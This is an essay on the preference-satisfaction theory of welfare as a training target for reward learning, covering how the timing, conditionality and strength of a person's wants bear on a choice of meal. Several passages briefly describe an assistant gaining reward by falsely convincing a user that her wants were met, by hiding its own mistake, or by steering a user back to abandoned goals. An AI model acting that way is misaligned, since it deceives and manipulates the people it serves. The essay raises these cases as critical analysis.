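# What a person wants, when, and how strongly: preferences as targets for reward learning

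## What does it mean to train a system on what a person wants, when, and how strongly?

Reward learning is the branch of machine learning in which engineers infer a goal for an AI system from what people say and do, instead of writing the goal themselves. The goal is expressed as a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each outcome or step. Training then adjusts the system to maximize the total. The best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), came to public attention with the release of ChatGPT, and developers still use it to shape how language models answer people.

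One proposal for what a reward function could represent comes from the philosophy of welfare, which asks how well a person's life goes for that person. According to the preference-satisfaction account, also called the desire-satisfaction theory, a person's welfare consists in getting what she wants. If she wants something at a certain time and with a certain strength, then getting it is good for her in proportion to that strength. This is almost precise enough to use as a training objective, but it doesn't specify which times count or what units strength is measured in. These gaps start to matter once a person's wants conflict or change.

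### From human data to a trained system

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on how developers train current language models, describes the standard procedure in three steps. Developers begin with a model that has learned to continue text, and train it on examples of questions with good answers until it answers questions itself. Next they collect preference data: people compare answers to the same question and mark the better one. From these comparisons the developers train a second model, the reward model, which takes in any answer and puts out a single number for how good it is. In the last step the first model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the first model's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In short, human data go in, a reward function comes out, and the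 developers train a policy on it. (A policy is a system's rule for choosing an action in each situation.)

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a goal that would explain observed behaviour. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. Where a program can check an answer, as with many mathematics problems, developers now often reward correctness, so no person has to judge each answer. Lambert places reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) within preference fine-tuning, the part of training that deals with style and with preferences that are hard to quantify.

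In reinforcement learning, the agent's only objective is to maximise total reward over the long run, according to the standard textbook definition quoted in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020). Any mistake in the reward function therefore becomes part of what the policy is trained to maximise.

### Target and evidence

The target of reward learning is what designers intend the learned reward function to represent. The evidence is the data they use to estimate it, such as comparisons, ratings, clicks or purchases. For example, a click on a headline is evidence, while the target might be what the person wants to read or what would be good for her to read.

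A learner that takes the evidence at face value may infer that people prefer clickbait, that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, or that chatbot users prefer flattery (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024, *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*). More generally, Lambert calls the reward signal "at best a proxy objective".

More data would help with some of these errors, but it cannot determine the target. *What is ambitious value learning?*, an essay on learning everything a human cares about from her behaviour, describes a thought experiment with no practical limits. Engineers have unlimited computing power and can place a person in any simulated situation, with false memories of her life so far, and record what she does. A reader objected that even this would not produce one answer, because someone given different life experiences becomes a different person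 with different values, so the experiments would return many goals. The essay's author suggested starting from the person as she is today, with her real memories, and added that anyone who fully accepts the objection has good reason to think the search for a "true human utility function" is doomed. The suggestion may be sensible, but it requires choosing a point in time, and nothing in the recorded behaviour makes today's version of the person the right one.

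Carroll and colleagues instead define a person's reward function, for working purposes, as whatever the best available learning technique would output if someone applied it to her now, in her current cognitive state, meaning the beliefs, moods and preferences that affect how she evaluates things. They use this definition because they doubt that engineers could ever find a "true" reward function, or that one exists. The definition accurately describes what learned reward functions contain. But it can't also serve as a target, because it makes the best available technique correct about the person by definition, even if the technique concludes that she wants clickbait.

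### Where the preference-satisfaction account fits

If designers aim to make a person's life go better, they can draw their target from a theory of welfare. Philosophers usually sort these theories into three families. Hedonists identify welfare with pleasure and the absence of pain. Objective-list theorists hold that certain things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Preference-satisfaction theorists hold that getting what she wants is good for her. The usual case against hedonism is Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that would feed a person pleasant experiences for the rest of her life; many people would not want to plug in. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) objects that, on an objective-list theory, something could benefit a person even if it had no appeal to her at all, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises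 the question of who gets to write the list. Critics of the preference-satisfaction account point out that people often want things that are bad for them. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI that actively supports human flourishing, declines to choose among the families because pleasures, fulfilled goals and objective goods contribute to one another. That is plausible as a description of a good life, but a designer who follows it still has to decide how much weight to give each ingredient.

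Designers can treat preferences as evidence of welfare or as the target itself, and economists have done both. Heathwood (2014), one of the main defenders of the desire-fulfillment account, recounts in the survey *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* that A.C. Pigou and other early welfare economists took welfare to consist of states of consciousness. They needed something measurable, so they used desires, expressed in money, as an indirect gauge. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated preference satisfaction as welfare itself. John Harsanyi held that in deciding what is good for an individual, "the ultimate criterion can only be his own wants and his own preferences". A research brief from an AI ethics institute in Munich, IEAI (2026), still follows the older reading and describes preference satisfaction as a proxy for welfare. Designers with either view could train the same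 reward model on the same comparisons, but they would disagree about when it had failed. If a user got exactly what she preferred and felt worse for it, only the designers who agreed with Pigou would count that as an error.

### The account in conditional form

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, gives the simplest version of the account as an if-then statement. Every time a person desires that something be the case, and it is the case, her desire has been satisfied and she is better off. Heathwood (2005), in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, adds the quantities. The value of a satisfied desire equals its intensity, the value of a frustrated desire equals minus its intensity, and the welfare in a life is the sum of all these values. Put together, the core of the account reads:

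> If person S wants p at time t with strength s, and p is the case, then p contributes s to S's welfare.

If p is not the case, the contribution is −s. Here p is a state of affairs, such as Alice eating a salad on Tuesday. Whether p is the case depends on the world, so S need not feel satisfied or even know that she got what she wanted. Theorists also agree that a want should count only if the person wants the thing for its own sake. Heathwood gives the example of someone who wants to switch on a CD player only because he wants to hear a band. If the player comes on but no music follows, he is no better off.

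Most or all desire theorists accept that stronger desires matter more, as Heathwood reports, but they disagree about whether it also matters how long a person has held a desire. Some also reject adding up satisfied desires. They hold that the best life for a person is the one she would most want to lead as a whole, even if it contains less total preference satisfaction than another.

"Conditional" here describes the form of the account, not the want, which may be entirely unconditional. The word has other uses in the same literature, two of which are relevant to reward learning.

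A conditional want lapses when some condition fails. Someone may want to go skydiving on his 40th birthday, but only if he still wants to when the day comes. His wishes about his own burial probably don't depend on his still having them at the time. The condition can also be a fact about the world or about the person's history. *preference conditional on circumstances and past preference*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of someone who prefers oranges if and only if she has been eating apples all week. When the condition fails, the natural reading is that the want can be neither satisfied nor frustrated, so it contributes zero to her welfare rather than −s.

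An origin condition is a requirement about where a want came from. If subliminal advertising makes someone want a gadget, it is doubtful whether getting it benefits him. Heathwood argues that a bad origin does not by itself disqualify a desire. If the buyer is still glad to have the gadget when it arrives, he is better off. A designer who disagrees can add to the if-part of the formula the condition that S came to want p independently of the system. This condition matters for systems that can alter the preferences they serve.

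### Why the form attracts designers

The account is appealing partly because it does not tell people what to want. People value friendship, truth, privacy, achievement and solitude as well as pleasure. If someone's life is full of these other things, and they are exactly what she wants, Heathwood says it would be "arrogant and paternalistic" for a hedonist to insist that her life is going badly because it contains too little pleasure. A company whose assistant serves millions of people with different ideas of a good life has a use for a training target that does not rank those ideas.

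The account also yields numerical strengths that add up to a total, which suits reinforcement learning because a reinforcement learning system maximises a total. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* makes this point about moral theories in general. It says AI will probably be easier to align with theories that share the structure of maximising reward over time under uncertainty, which favours utilitarianism and its relatives. This makes the account convenient, but it doesn't show that welfare really has that structure, so a designer who adopts the account because it fits the software is reasoning backwards.

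*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) goes further and rejects the whole approach, which it labels "preferentist". It argues that AI researchers should stop using preferences as the basis for describing what people do and for deciding what AI systems ought to do. It also argues that preference-based approaches cannot properly address problems including preference change and the difficulty of inferring preferences from behaviour. A defender of the account can reply that a system built on some other notion of the good would also have to learn about it from people whose views change.

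A training target that is neutral about what people should want must still specify which of their wants to follow when these differ from one day to the next.

### Alice's Tuesday meal

Carroll and colleagues open their paper with a case of this kind. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food.

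The version below adds a third day and some invented numbers. The meal is on Tuesday, and the choice is between a salad and a burger. During the three days, Alice learns nothing new about food or her health, and the assistant does nothing to change her mind.

| Person | Time of wanting | Object | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Monday | to eat salad rather than a burger on Tuesday | 6 |
| Alice | Tuesday | to eat a burger rather than salad on Tuesday | 8 |
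| Alice | Wednesday | to have eaten salad rather than a burger on Tuesday | 5 |

Each record has the four parts in the formula: a person, a time, an object and a strength. The strengths are margins because Alice is comparing two meals. According to her Monday preference, salad is better for her than a burger by 6. (Under Heathwood's rule, a single want of strength 3 for the salad would produce that margin, since she would gain 3 if she got it and lose 3 if she didn't.) The example makes the substantial assumption that the 6 on Monday and the 5 on Wednesday are measured on the same scale.

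An ordinary reward function doesn't represent when a person wants something. In the standard formalism, the Markov decision process, the function takes a situation, an action and the resulting situation, and returns one number. The situation can include the date of a meal, so the function can represent when the meal happens. But "Alice eats salad on Tuesday" still receives a single number, although Alice evaluates it differently on each of the three days. If engineers fit the function to Monday's data, they get Monday's preference, and if they pool all three days, they get some compromise between them. A reward model for a language model usually doesn't represent who holds the preference either, because developers train it on comparisons from many people.

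Carroll and colleagues propose a formalism, the Dynamic Reward Markov Decision Process, with a separate reward function for each cognitive state the person could be in, so Monday's Alice and Tuesday's Alice can evaluate the same meal differently. They argue that designers who instead keep a single function and add the person's cognitive state to the description of the situation must still decide whose evaluation to use. If the function scores each moment by the person's state at that moment, the designers have chosen to let Tuesday's Alice judge Tuesday's meal, and they need to defend that choice. Any other way of scoring also requires them to choose whose evaluation the function uses.

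Given the records in the table, the better meal for Alice depends on which days we count. If we count only Tuesday's preference, the burger is better by 8. If we count all three days equally, salad is better by 6 + 5 − 8 = 3. The two calculations would agree only if the strength of her Tuesday craving were above 11. The assistant has to order one meal or the other, and the account as stated does not determine which. The formula includes a time t at which Alice wants something, but no rule for how t must relate to the time of the meal.

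## When does getting what one wanted count?

Every want involves two times, the time u when the person has it and the time v when the thing she wants happens. If Alice is thirsty and wants a drink now, u and v are the same, and it is easy to say when she benefits from getting one. But her wants on Monday and Wednesday are about Tuesday's meal, which is in the future on Monday and in the past on Wednesday. Defenders of the preference-satisfaction account disagree about both kinds of case.

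They state their positions in words, and the notation K(u,v) below is not theirs, but one formula covers most of what they say:

> W = Σᵤ Σᵥ K(u,v) · s(u,v)

W is the welfare in a person's life. s(u,v) is the strength, at time u, of her want about what happens at time v. It is positive if she gets what she wanted and negative if she doesn't. K(u,v) is the weight given to wants with those two dates. If K is always 1, all wants count in full. A theorist who ignores wants about the past sets K to 0 whenever u is later than v.

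In Alice's case v is always Tuesday and the strengths are margins, so ordering salad rather than a burger changes her welfare by

> 6·K(Monday, Tuesday) − 8·K(Tuesday, Tuesday) + 5·K(Wednesday, Tuesday)

When all three weights are 1, salad is better by 3, as before. A designer who thinks the burger is better for her needs a reason to drop or reduce one of the positive terms.

### Whether a want counts, and when its benefit falls

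Dorsey (2011), in *Desire-satisfaction and Welfare as Temporal*, describes a man who wants, in January 2010, to climb Mount Everest sometime in 2012. During 2011 he develops an aversion to the idea, but in 2012 circumstances force him to climb it anyway. Does the climb benefit him, and if so, which part of his life does it improve?

The weights K determine whether the climb benefits the man, but not when. Suppose K is 1, so that the want of 2010 counts. On the time-of-desire view, which Dorsey defends, he benefits when he has the want, so the climb makes 12 January 2010 a better day for him. On the time-of-object view, he benefits in 2012, while he is climbing and hating it. Eden Lin's later-time view places the benefit at whichever of the two dates comes later. For the climber that is again 2012, but a want about the past would benefit someone only once he had it. Duncan Purves assigns the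 benefit to the two dates taken together, excluding the time between them. All these theorists can agree that the climb's contribution to the man's life as a whole is the strength of his want in 2010 minus the strength of his aversion in 2012.

Other theorists change K itself. Concurrentists count a want only if the person has it at the time when its object happens, so K is 1 when u = v and 0 otherwise. Choo (2025), in *Desire Satisfaction and Temporal Well-Being*, defends a position in between. He counts wants about the present and the past, but a want about the future counts for nothing if the person has lost it by the time its object arrives. Here is what happens to Alice, day by day, if she eats salad rather than a burger:

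| View | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time-of-desire | +6 | −8 | +5 | +3 |
| Time-of-object | 0 | +3 | 0 | +3 |
| Later-time | 0 | −2 | +5 | +3 |
| Concurrentism | 0 | −8 | 0 | −8 |
| Choo's view | 0 | −8 | +5 | −3 |

Theorists in the top three rows disagree about how good Alice's Tuesday was, but they would all tell the assistant to order salad. Only a change in K changes the total, and therefore what they would tell it to order.

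This holds as long as a lifetime total is a plain sum of benefits whose sizes are already fixed. Some philosophers think a life that begins badly and ends well is better than one that does the reverse, even if the sum is the same, so for them the dates matter. Dates also matter when engineers train a system with a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for slightly less. If they credit salad with its 6 on Monday, that 6 counts for slightly more than if they credit it on Tuesday.

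### Placing the benefit

Dorsey's case for the time-of-desire view starts from the familiar objection that an objective list may hold no appeal for the person it is supposed to benefit. This objection rests on what philosophers call resonance, the requirement that whatever is good for a person must attract her to some degree. Dorsey argues that the time-of-object view has the same problem, because on that view the climber benefits in 2012 from something he doesn't want in 2012. If benefits occur at particular times, they should occur when the person has the want. The blog post *Locating the benefit of future-directed desires* (2013) reaches the same conclusion on the grounds that the climb would be desirable for the sake of the man as he was in 2010, since he was the one who wanted it.

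An obvious worry about the time-of-desire view is that the benefit arrives before the event that produces it. Choo draws an analogy with an academic who has applied for tenure and whose university will approve the application next month. She doesn't have tenure yet, because one of the conditions is still missing. Donald Bruckner, who defends the view, replies that later events often settle what an earlier event was. A shooting becomes a killing only if the victim dies, perhaps weeks afterwards. In the same way, if a woman wants in 2025 to be pregnant in 2026, and she will be, her want already counts as satisfied in 2025.

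Choo answers that if a truth about the future can stand in for the pregnancy, one could also stand in for the want. The woman's want would then have been satisfied in 1999, before she had it. That would be absurd, but I doubt Bruckner has to accept that conclusion.

 

Resonance gives him a reason to treat the two conditions differently, because nothing can matter to a person before she wants it, but she can already care about something in the future.

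Lin's later-time view avoids early benefits, on the principle that nobody receives a benefit until all the conditions for it have been met. *Asymmetrism and the Magnitudes of Welfare Benefits* (Forcehimes 2019) illustrates the view's appeal with two cases. This morning you want to have thanked the host in last night's speech, and you did thank him, though you had no desire to at the time. If this benefits you, it benefits you today. Today you also want a journal to accept your paper tomorrow. It will, but by then depression will have taken away the desire. If the acceptance benefits you, it does so tomorrow. Lin holds that the later-time view is the best option for people who think a want and its object can occur at different times and still produce a benefit, but he doesn't endorse it outright. Its weak point is resonance, because you won't care about the paper tomorrow, when the acceptance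 is supposed to benefit you.

Forcehimes adds a problem about the size of the benefit. Suppose that on Monday you form a desire of strength 12 that your country hold the most Olympic gold medals, and you lose interest after Wednesday. Your country takes the lead on Tuesday and loses it at midnight on Friday. On Lin's view, you benefit from Tuesday to Friday, because the benefit lasts as long as either the desire or its object does. If the 12 units spread evenly over those days, you get 3 a day. But if you die at midnight on Wednesday, the same 12 units spread over only two days, so you get 6 a day, and your death doubles the benefit you get on Tuesday.

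Lin could instead count the full 12 units every day. Forcehimes then imagines a five-year-old who forms a desire of strength 1 that there be other life in the universe, and drops it the next day. If there is such life, and the child lives to 75, that one-day desire will have produced over 25,000 units of benefit. Here a theory about when benefits occur does change the lifetime total, because it also determines how many days they last. The time-of-desire view avoids this result because its benefits stop when the desire does, but it still leaves open how to weigh a long-held desire against a brief one.

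### Wanting it at the time

Concurrentism has the simplest motivation of these positions. Heathwood, who proposed it in 2005, gives the example of someone who desires fame today and gets it tomorrow, when he no longer wants it. On Heathwood's view, his desire was never satisfied. Sarch's *Desire Satisfactionism and Time* (2013) quotes a similar idea from R.M. Hare's *Moral Thinking* (1981). Hare separates what a person wants now for now, and will want later for later, from what she wants now for later. He suggests that we could define the greatest happiness using only the first kind of preference, so that the happiest man is the one who most "has, at all times, what he prefers to have at those times". That definition would include Alice's craving on Tuesday but not her plan on Monday.

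Choo supports part of this with the case of Gary, who at 21 loves Japanese culture and joins a Japanese company in the hope of living in Japan. By his late twenties he has lost all interest. At 30 the company posts him there for two years. He doesn't mind going, and the posting doesn't conflict with anything else he wants, yet it seems odd to say that living in Japan benefits him because of what he wanted at 21.

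Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, also defends concurrentism. He argues that if the benefit at each moment equals the strength of the want at that moment, then someone who no longer wants a thing gets no benefit from it. He also argues from a case in which someone wants a thing only while she lacks it. For example, a woman might long for the city throughout her years in the country, then move and long for the country. She wanted to live in each place and did live in each, so on the time-of-desire view both wants benefit her, although she never had what she wanted when she wanted it.

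This is a good objection if her wants have no dates in them. If in 2015 she wanted to be living in the city in 2015, she didn't get what she wanted, and any theorist can say so. Forrester accepts that his counterexample depends on undated wants. Alice's wants are all about Tuesday, so his counterexample gives her assistant's designer no reason to ignore what she wanted on Monday.

Critics of concurrentism often point out how many desires it leaves out. Ben Bradley objected in 2009 that a great many of our desires concern the future, and that on this view none of them affects our welfare. A concurrentist can still count a desire about the future if it lasts until the desired thing happens. Choo replies that the number of desires the view leaves out doesn't show that it is wrong. If everyone took a drug that made them care very little about the present, their few remaining desires about the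 present would still matter.

Dorsey's objection is harder to answer. Preference-satisfaction theorists accept that something can be good or bad for a person without entering her experience. If doctors lie to a patient about her condition, and she wanted the truth, she is worse off even if she never finds out. Dorsey asks why a gap in time between a want and its object should matter when a gap between the event and her experience doesn't. Choo prefers a comparison with distance in space, in which a man in Singapore is worse off if his wife is unfaithful to him on the moon. Bradley came to reject this type of argument, on the grounds that we talk about good days but not about being better off *here*. As Choo says, that observation bears on whether benefits have dates, but it doesn't show that a want and its object must occur at the same time.

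Wants about the past are the strongest evidence against concurrentism. Choo's example is Helen, who sang karaoke at university without caring how well she sang. At fifty she takes up singing seriously, looks at old photographs and wants to have sung well. If she did, that seems good for her at fifty rather than at university. Sarch discusses a case from Phil Bricker in which a man achieves all the goals he set himself in his youth, then looks back in old age with disgust at how he spent his time. For a strict concurrentist, his later judgement does not reduce his welfare. Alice's regret on Wednesday would likewise matter only because regret is unpleasant and she presumably wants not to feel it while she feels it.

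Choo thinks that Helen benefits and Gary does not. He relies on two principles from above: a person benefits only while she has the want, and only once everything the benefit requires has happened. The singing has already happened when Helen forms her wish, so both principles allow her to benefit. Gary no longer has his wish when he arrives in Japan, so he never benefits. Choo admits that not everyone shares his intuitions about the two cases. His view also implies that carrying out a dead person's will does her no good, so he has to explain our duty to respect it without appealing to her welfare. If his view is applied to Alice, her plan for Tuesday doesn't count once she has dropped it, her hindsight counts in full, and the burger is better by 3.

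### Whether she has to know

Forrester adds to concurrentism the requirement that a person benefits only if she is aware, at the time, that she is getting what she wants. He describes an author in a repressive country who has a friend smuggle his manuscript abroad. The book comes out and readers admire it, but he never hears about it. Forrester thinks that the author is no better off, and that anyone who denies this should be willing to accept a dollar for forgetting that all her desires have come true. Learning the news too late doesn't help either. If you wanted a friend to get a promotion, but a quarrel ends your goodwill before you hear that she got it, you never benefit.

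People who think undiscovered lies and betrayals harm their victims will reject this requirement. They can say that most people also want to *know* whether they got what they wanted, and that the author is worse off because this second want goes unmet. Forrester replies with the example of a dog that wants its owner home while the owner is hiding in the bathroom. The dog has no concept of knowledge, so it can't want to know anything, yet it seems to benefit only when it finds the owner. But a hedonist could explain this just as easily, since the dog also starts to enjoy itself only when it finds the owner.

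No choice of K can express awareness, because K depends only on dates. The formula needs another factor, equal to 1 when the person is aware and 0 when she isn't. How this factor is defined would affect how a trained system behaves. In 2006 Heathwood proposed that believing one has got what one wants is enough to benefit. With that as the target, an assistant could score well by convincing Alice, falsely, that she had got what she wanted. Under Forrester's condition a false belief adds nothing to the score, because a person can't be aware of something that isn't true. But if the condition also applies to frustrated wants, an assistant that ordered the wrong meal could avoid the penalty by hiding the mistake. In the original case Alice can see what she is eating, so the condition changes nothing, and the burger is still better by 8.

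### Wants a person has outgrown

If K is 1 everywhere, an adult's welfare depends partly on what he wanted as a child. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes someone who, between the ages of 7 and 24, wanted above all to be a poet. He knew that other careers might tempt him, and he wanted to be a poet even if he later wanted something else. Now he has no desire to write. Parfit thinks most people would find it hard to believe that he still has a strong reason to try. According to Sarch, Richard Brandt had published a case with the same structure in 1979. This objection is serious for a designer, because an assistant trained with these weights, and with a long enough record of its user, would gain reward by steering him back towards poetry even if he were content in another career.

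One possible reply is that people may ignore wants they lost through a change of mind. If someone wanted a thing because he thought it valuable, and he no longer thinks so, the want has lost its basis. Parfit finds this plausible for such cases, but it doesn't cover the former poet, who thinks poetry is as worthwhile as ever and has become interested in other things.

Parfit's other example suggests that some past wants may count. For fifty years a man works to save Venice and pays into a fund for it. Then he develops a new passion and stops caring about the city. If past wants count as much as present ones, and wants count for more when they are strong and long-lasting, it may be worse for him to stop paying, even though he will never again want to pay. That conclusion is uncomfortable, but fifty years of devotion are harder to dismiss than a boy's ambition. Setting K to 0 for all past wants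 would treat the two cases alike.

### Wants that lapse

Some past wants are easy to set aside because they count only if the person still has them when the time comes. The wish to go skydiving on one's 40th birthday is an example. Parfit calls such desires "implicitly conditional on their own persistence" and gives the example of wanting to go swimming when the moon rises.

Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley built a general theory of desire around such cases in 2008. They argue that the usual philosophical view of desire gives wrong answers. On that view, a desire relates a person to one thing, the state of affairs she wants, and it is satisfied if that state of affairs comes about and frustrated if it doesn't. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, reconstructs their argument with a man called Tom, who wants to eat and then loses his appetite. The usual view implies that his earlier desire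 was satisfied if he eats anyway to avoid offending his host, and frustrated if he goes to bed without eating, but neither seems right.

They solve this by dividing a desire into two parts, an object and a condition. Tom's object is that he eats, and his condition is that he still wants to. If the condition fails, the desire is *cancelled*, meaning it is neither satisfied nor frustrated. The blog post *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008) reports their comparison with a conditional bet, which nobody wins or loses if the condition isn't met. Ordinary desires also fit the theory, with a trivial condition that always holds.

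In the formula, cancellation is one more factor, equal to 0 for a want whose condition has failed and 1 for every other want. Suppose that on Monday Alice wanted salad only on condition that she would still want it on Tuesday. By Tuesday she doesn't, so her 6 drops out. The meals and the strengths of her wants are the same as before, but the sum goes from 6 − 8 + 5, which favours salad by 3, to −8 + 5, which favours the burger by 3.

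Choo's view gives the same total, but the two approaches differ in other cases. Choo removes every want about the future that a person has lost by the time it matters, while cancellation removes only wants that the person made conditional on still having them. Cancellation therefore leaves the Venice campaigner's fifty years in the sum. It also leaves in the young poet's ambition, so it only partly answers Brandt. Sarch, citing Krister Bykvist, notes that preferences expressing a person's ideals generally don't seem to depend on the person continuing to hold them.

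Choo argues that conditional wants support his view either way. If all wants about the future are conditional, satisfying one can't benefit a person who no longer has it, as he claims. If some are unconditional, we can suppose that Gary's wish to live in Japan was one of them, and the posting still seems to do him no good. This second step is less convincing when the want is more serious. Choo himself wants to take care of his wife when he is old, whether or not he wants to then. If he stopped wanting to, it's not obvious that his present wish would count for nothing.

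Shaw thinks the puzzle about Tom arises because "satisfied" has several meanings. It can mean that what the person wanted came about, or that the desire ended in the normal way, as hunger does when someone eats. If Tom eats out of politeness, what he wanted has come about, but his desire had already ended without food. Separating these meanings removes the contradiction, so Shaw denies that the case calls for a new theory of desire or a third category of cancelled desires. He suggests that a desire conditional on its own persistence is just one that stops giving anyone a reason to act once it is gone. The wish for a moonlit swim is like this, but a dead woman's wish for a particular song at her funeral is not, since it still gives her executor a reason to play it.

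Whichever account is right, a designer should give a lapsed want a value of zero, but Shaw's account makes it harder to say when. On his analysis, if Tom goes to bed hungry for nothing, his old desire counts as unsatisfied, and a rule that subtracts the strength of every unsatisfied desire would penalize him. The designer would need a separate test for whether the desire still gives a reason, and Shaw leaves open why only some desires do.

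A want that is outweighed by a stronger one is also easy to mistake for one that has been cancelled. *Desires with Presuppositions* objects to McDaniel and Bradley's suggestion that an ordinary desire for a friend's happiness is conditional on that happiness not having terrible consequences. If making Bob happy would kill a billion people, we still want him to be happy, and can regret that he isn't, but we want to avoid the deaths more. Bradley agreed in the comments that this was the better description. Similarly, someone who wants tea with sugar and finds there is no sugar still wants both, and is disappointed. To tell whether a want has survived, the post proposes asking whether missing out is in some way bad from the person's own point of view. Alice's craving on Tuesday might cancel her plan or only outweigh it. If it only outweighs the plan, the 6 stays in the sum.

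### What a learner would have to ask

Ordinary comparisons between options wouldn't reveal whether Alice's want is conditional on her still having it. If a learner asks her on Monday to choose between salad and a burger for Tuesday, she picks salad either way, because she still wants it when she answers. The learner has to ask about a situation in which she no longer wants it.

Parfit's Venice campaigner tests whether his want is conditional by asking himself whether he wants Venice saved even if he later stops wanting it. He answers yes. An assistant could ask Alice on Monday, "If you no longer want salad tomorrow, should I still order it?" If she says yes, her want is unconditional and its 6 stays in the sum. In Carroll and colleagues' story, Alice makes this clear without being asked when she tells the assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food.

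If Alice says no, the learner still can't tell whether her want for salad would be cancelled or outweighed. She may mean that the salad would no longer matter to her, or that it would matter less than a craving for something else. A better question removes the competing want: "Suppose that tomorrow you don't care what you eat. Would getting the burger be any worse for you?" Choo uses the same control when he makes Gary indifferent to Japan rather than opposed to it. If Alice says the burger would be no worse, her want for salad is conditional. If she says it would be worse, the learner should ask why. If her only reason is that salad is healthier, she probably wants health for its own sake, and the learner has recorded the wrong object.

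The cause of the change may also matter to Alice. She might be happy for an ordinary shift in appetite to cancel her plan, but not for exhaustion or an advertisement to cancel it. Sarch considers a similar possibility for a lifelong atheist who asks for a priest on his deathbed. Perhaps all the atheist's desires are conditional on not arising merely from confusion, in which case his request would be cancelled. Sarch points out that we can equally well imagine an atheist whose request has no such condition, so a learner can't assume one on a person's behalf. It has to ask about each likely cause, and it should ask on Monday, because the condition is part of what Alice wants then. By Tuesday, she wants a burger and has a motive to report that the plan has lapsed.

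A person may not yet have an answer to even a well-chosen question. *Theorizing about Desire* (2008), another post on the same blog, reports a suggestion by the philosopher Liz Harman about children who want to be firemen when they grow up. Their desires look conditional on still wanting the job as adults, but Harman thinks many of them are unconditional desires that the children haven't thought through, since they take it for granted that they will still want the job. The post argues for calling the desire conditional, because this explains why a child who grows up to be a dentist instead has lost nothing. If Harman is right, though, a child who hears the question for the first time has to make up his mind, and his answer is partly a new decision rather than a report of what he wanted before.

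## What is the strength of a preference, and can a learner recover it?

The strengths in Alice's table are invented. A real assistant would have to estimate them from what she says and does, and its designer would first have to decide what "strength" means. It can mean how strongly a want motivates someone to act, how much the thing wanted appeals to them, or how important they judge it to be. These can easily differ. Most people with a job, for example, rarely feel any desire to keep it, but would put keeping it near the top of a list of things they want.

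Decision theorists use another measure, utility, which they derive from the risks a person would take. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, a book manuscript on how to decide when one's values will change, sets out the procedure, which goes back to Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Give the person's worst outcome any number and her best outcome a higher one, say 0 and 10. For an outcome o in between, find the probability p at which she is indifferent between having o for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. Then:

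> U(o) = p · U(best) + (1 − p) · U(worst)

Suppose we measure the utility of Alice's dinners on a scale from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best. On Monday, the dinner she most wants for Tuesday is salad, and the worst outcome is no dinner. She is indifferent between a burger for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of salad and a 60% chance of no dinner, so the burger has a utility of 4, which is 6 less than salad's. On Tuesday, she wants the burger most, and she is indifferent between salad for certain and a gamble with a 20% chance of the burger and an 80% chance of no dinner. Salad now has a utility of 2, which is 8 less than the burger's.

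Alice only has to say which of two options she prefers, or that she doesn't mind, and her answers still show how far apart the options are. But Pettigrew treats gambles as a way to measure desire, much as a thermometer measures temperature, not as a definition of it, and the measurement can be wrong. If Alice dislikes gambling, she may refuse to trade a guaranteed burger for a gamble until the chance of salad reaches 60%. The burger would then score 6, and her preference for salad over the burger would look a third weaker than it is.

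Engineers rely on the same theory whenever they train a reward model to predict a single number. Lambert explains in his textbook chapter *The Nature of Preferences* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem justifies this in principle, but that people's preferences don't meet its assumptions in practice, because they drift and can depend even on how a screen displays the options.

### Choosing without being attracted

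The gap between action and attraction matters most to a learner that sees only behaviour. Heathwood (2019), in *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, takes an example from Justin Gosling. After a morning at his desk, Gosling longs for a walk in the country. A note arrives from a depressed acquaintance, and with a sinking heart Gosling visits him instead. Gosling says he didn't want to visit the man at all. Someone might reply that he must have wanted to, since he was free to go for his walk and didn't.

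Heathwood thinks both are right, because "want" has two senses. In the behavioural sense, a person wants whatever she is disposed to try to get. Her strongest want is for the option she would choose, the next strongest is for the one she would choose if the first weren't available, and so on. This ranks her wants but doesn't measure how much stronger one is than another, unless we also consider her choices between gambles. In the other sense, a person wants something if she is genuinely attracted to it, and the strength of the want is how much it appeals to her.

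Heathwood holds that only genuine attraction matters to welfare. He describes two friends who both badly want the last slice of pizza. One says she is full and lets the other have it. She craves it all evening, though she would make the same choice again. A learner watching her would infer that she prefers to give the slice away, and it would predict her choices correctly. But if Heathwood is right, she chose the option that was worse for her, so a reward function fitted to her choices would have the wrong sign as a measure of her welfare. In a more realistic version, she also enjoys seeing her friend eat and would feel guilty if she took the slice. Heathwood accepts that these attractions and aversions could make giving it away better for her, but the learner would observe the same choice in both versions.

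A want can also be strong in one sense and weak in the other. In a case Heathwood borrows from Fred Feldman, a woman called Lois overhears other museum visitors say how horrible it would be to be eaten by a dinosaur. She agrees, but feels no emotion. If strength depends on what she would choose or pay for, her want not to be eaten is one of the strongest she has all day. That want is satisfied, yet her day is no better than if she had never heard the remark.

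Economists have tended to prefer the behavioural sense because they can observe choices. Heathwood points out that being easy to measure doesn't make a theory of welfare true. That is fair, but a designer can't train a system on attractions that nobody has recorded, so she would need other evidence, such as reports of how people feel about each option. The meal could depend on whether Alice says salad appeals to her on Monday. If it doesn't, and she chooses it only because it is sensible, then on Heathwood's view her 6 doesn't count towards the sum, and the burger wins by 3.

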